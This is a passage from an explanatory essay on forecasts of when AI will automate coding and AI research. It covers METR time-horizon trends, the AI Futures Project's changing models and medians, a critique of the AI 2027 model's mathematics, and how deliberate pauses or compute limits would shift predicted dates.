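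The forecast of 2032 does not depend on explosive growth. In most of Kwa's simulations, software efficiency grows slightly slower than exponentially, because automation does not fully make up for ideas getting harder to find. Even an unfavourable β of 0.9 delays the median only to 2034. But the model's parameter values are educated guesses, and the model can't be tested against past data because AI automated very little research before 2025.

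Users can enter any path for future compute into the web tool, which converts it into a path for the time horizon. The tool uses the same assumptions as the original forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, so it also leaves out any speed-up from AI research.

The three forecasts are further apart than their dates suggest, because they are for different milestones. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo assumed that an automated coder needs a one-year horizon at 80% success, which is equivalent to roughly five years at 50%, or about six doublings beyond one month. If horizons reach one month in 2033 and then double every 20 months, about a third of the old pace, they would reach five years at 50% around 2043. Kokotajlo's median at the time was mid-2028. Most of the 15-year gap comes from disagreements about compute, AI research and whether doublings get easier.

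### Do later doublings get easier?

The AI Futures Project expects time horizons to grow superexponentially even without automated AI research. Its main argument, which Kwa and colleagues also make about AGI, is that a system that can do any task has an infinite horizon, so the doublings have to speed up at some point.

A second argument is that someone who can plan and carry out a week of work may need few new skills to do the same for a year, while going from an hour to a week requires many. Each step is between five and six doublings, but in 2025 the group suggested that the step from a week to a year might be about twice as easy.

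The table shows what this would do to the example. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Time horizon | Every doubling takes 131 days | Doublings get 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One month of human work (167 hours) | 15 months | 13 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 30 months | 22 months |
| Five years (10,000 hours) | 40 months | 27 months |
| 500 years (1 million hours) | 69 months | 35 months |
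| Unlimited | never | 43 months |

The assumption hardly affects the predicted date of the one-month milestone but largely determines the dates of the later ones. It can't be tested well yet, because the two-month difference it makes to the arrival of a one-month horizon is within the error of METR's measurements.

The same sensitivity appears in the AI Futures Model. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth moved the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. If horizons also doubled every four months at the start, the predicted date was 2030. According to METR, changing this one parameter can move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa left time horizons out of the simpler model because of this sensitivity.

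The argument from infinite horizons doesn't show when growth will speed up or whether it will do so gradually. Horizons could double at a steady pace for another decade and then jump when someone finds a way for AI systems to learn on the job. Longer tasks may also need skills that shorter ones don't. A person can do many one-week programming jobs by following tutorials, but a one-year project may require years of experience, and AI systems have far fewer examples of such projects to train on.

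### A critic of the 2025 model

A computational physicist made this last objection in a long review of the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Most of the review concerned the model's mathematics. In the superexponential version, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon became infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in this formula, so the curve reached infinity around the start of 2029 whether AI systems began with a horizon of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

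With exponential growth, starting at 15 nanoseconds would have added 36 doublings, or more than 13 years. The example is artificial, but it shows that METR's measured horizons had little influence on the long-run forecast. The forecast depended on the first doubling time and the 10% figure, and the model treated that figure as certain.

The critic also found the evidence for superexponential growth weak. The faster trend since 2024 could be a one-time gain from agent training. The group also cited the shorter delay between training a model and releasing it, but the critic pointed out that this supports the opposite conclusion, because it makes progress look faster on a chart of release dates than it really is.

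Lifland checked the review before publication and accepted some of it, but disagreed about the method. He agreed to remove the argument about release delays, and his updated version of the model treated the 10% as uncertain. The December 2025 model lets users choose exponential or slower growth. Kokotajlo still preferred superexponential growth for theoretical reasons, although he called himself "quite nervous" about relying so heavily on METR's trend.

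The group also found other errors in its 2025 model. The model ignored diminishing returns to software research, so if AI permanently doubled research productivity, software progress stayed twice as fast forever. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. With Lifland's median settings, the new model's date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder, was December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old model.

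About two of those five years came from weaker effects of AI research, one from slower growth in compute and staff, one from including compute for experiments, and one from new parameter values. The forecast changed more because of better modelling than because of eight months of new data.

### Replacing the time horizon

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had reduced its reliance on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. It now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version of this forecast assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder requires an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive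 in about May 2028.

If the true uplift was only 1.2, near the results of METR's trials, the extra speed has to grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes 33 months and delays the date by a year. The date is therefore less sensitive to the uplift than to the shape of horizon growth, but the uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months is based partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff.

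The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The same people chose the values for each method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

### What the slower forecasts imply

Toby Ord's view of reinforcement learning implies that growth slows once reinforcement learning compute has caught up with pretraining compute. Rough figures derived from his estimates give a doubling time of a little over five months, so the example, a single step of 3.4 doublings, takes about 18 months. That is only three months longer than on the trend since 2023, because that trend already includes a slow year. Ord also reads METR's results for Anthropic as a 1.4-fold speed-up rather than 1.9-fold, which means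 the example would take about 10 months instead of under 8. Ord's view and the fast view therefore differ by less than a year on this example.

The gap that Naam found between METR's tasks and real research work makes a much larger difference. If an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one year on OpenAI's own work, that horizon has to double almost 13 times from its October level of about 16 minutes. This would take until early 2032 if it doubled every five months, as the company's 50% horizon did, but about 25 years at the pace of the 80% horizon from March to October.

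The longer figure is based on two poorly measured points, and a one-year horizon is harder to reach on real work than on METR's tidier tasks. Even so, the choice of tasks and success rate can matter as much as any of the forces that change the growth rate.

Expert surveys help little in choosing between these views. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics with median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of all occupations. The two questions concern similar abilities, so the gap of almost 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

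### How earlier forecasts have done

*AI 2027* provides the best test, because it contained many dated predictions. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later estimate raised this to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

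At 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, reaching an automated coder would take 28 months instead of 21, which moves the date from the start of 2027 to the middle of that year. The scenario was too fast, but it was far closer to the measured pace than a forecast of no acceleration since 2024 would have been. Its political predictions were less accurate. By the middle of 2026, China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

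Forecasters who expected a slowdown also made errors. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought horizon growth would probably slow within a year or two, for the same reason as Ord. But growth stayed fast through early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's to 4.5. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar revision after Claude Opus 4.5 and then 4.6 exceeded its author's expectations.

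The AI Futures Project's medians moved quickly during 2026:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Before METR's November report | Superhuman AI researcher | around the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

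The last change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI now speeds up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. This is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though three months earlier the group had judged reality to be behind it. Under their model, this result had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest in the group.

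They responded with several new forecasts. Extending recent growth in research taste as a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's measure of how much research AI automates gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of AI's help gives mid-2028. None of these three forecasts assumes that AI research will speed up progress any further.

The group also kept only the AI Futures Model simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. This date deserves less weight than the others because it comes from the small fraction of simulations in which AI helps most. If METR's estimate is too high, the method selects the wrong simulations. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast became slower.

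Seven months earlier, the same forecasters hadn't expected even the automated coder until 2028 or 2030. Changes this large suggest that the uncertainty was greater than the forecasts implied, though they don't show that the new dates are wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But he would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

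### What deliberate pauses would change

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. The group first stated this assumption clearly in August 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, so the assumption already doesn't fully hold.

A complete stop has a level effect. If all leading developers stopped work for three months and then resumed at the old pace, every later milestone would come three months later. In the example, 15 months would become 18, and just under 8 would become just under 11. A stop by one developer would delay the best time horizon only if no competitor took the lead.

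Most pauses are less complete. A developer that stops training but keeps receiving chips and improving its algorithms can start its next run with more compute and better methods, so it may recover much of the lost time. Progress slows more if it also switches off the AI agents that help its researchers. By METR's central figures, AI's additional help makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, so three months without that help would set the developer back by a little over one month of progress at the current pace.

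A lasting limit on compute would lower the growth rate of time horizons. The AI Futures Project changed its model in 2026 to simulate training runs explicitly, partly to estimate the effect of policies that reduce compute for AI development. In the example, a rule that halved the growth rate would delay the one-month milestone by 15 months on the trend since 2023, and by less than eight months if automated AI research had already made growth 1.9 times as fast.

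Pauses also make these forecasts harder to score. If developers stop for two months in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of that year, the forecasters can fairly ask for about two more months, but not two more years. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, and if developers follow that advice, nobody will learn whether the forecast for development at full speed was right.

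Judging how much a pause has slowed progress requires a measure that outsiders can follow. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower values are better. OpenAI asked other developers to publish the same figures and proposed using them to pace development. The figures would show whether pretraining progress was speeding up or slowing down, but they could miss gains from agent training, which can lengthen time horizons without improving text prediction.
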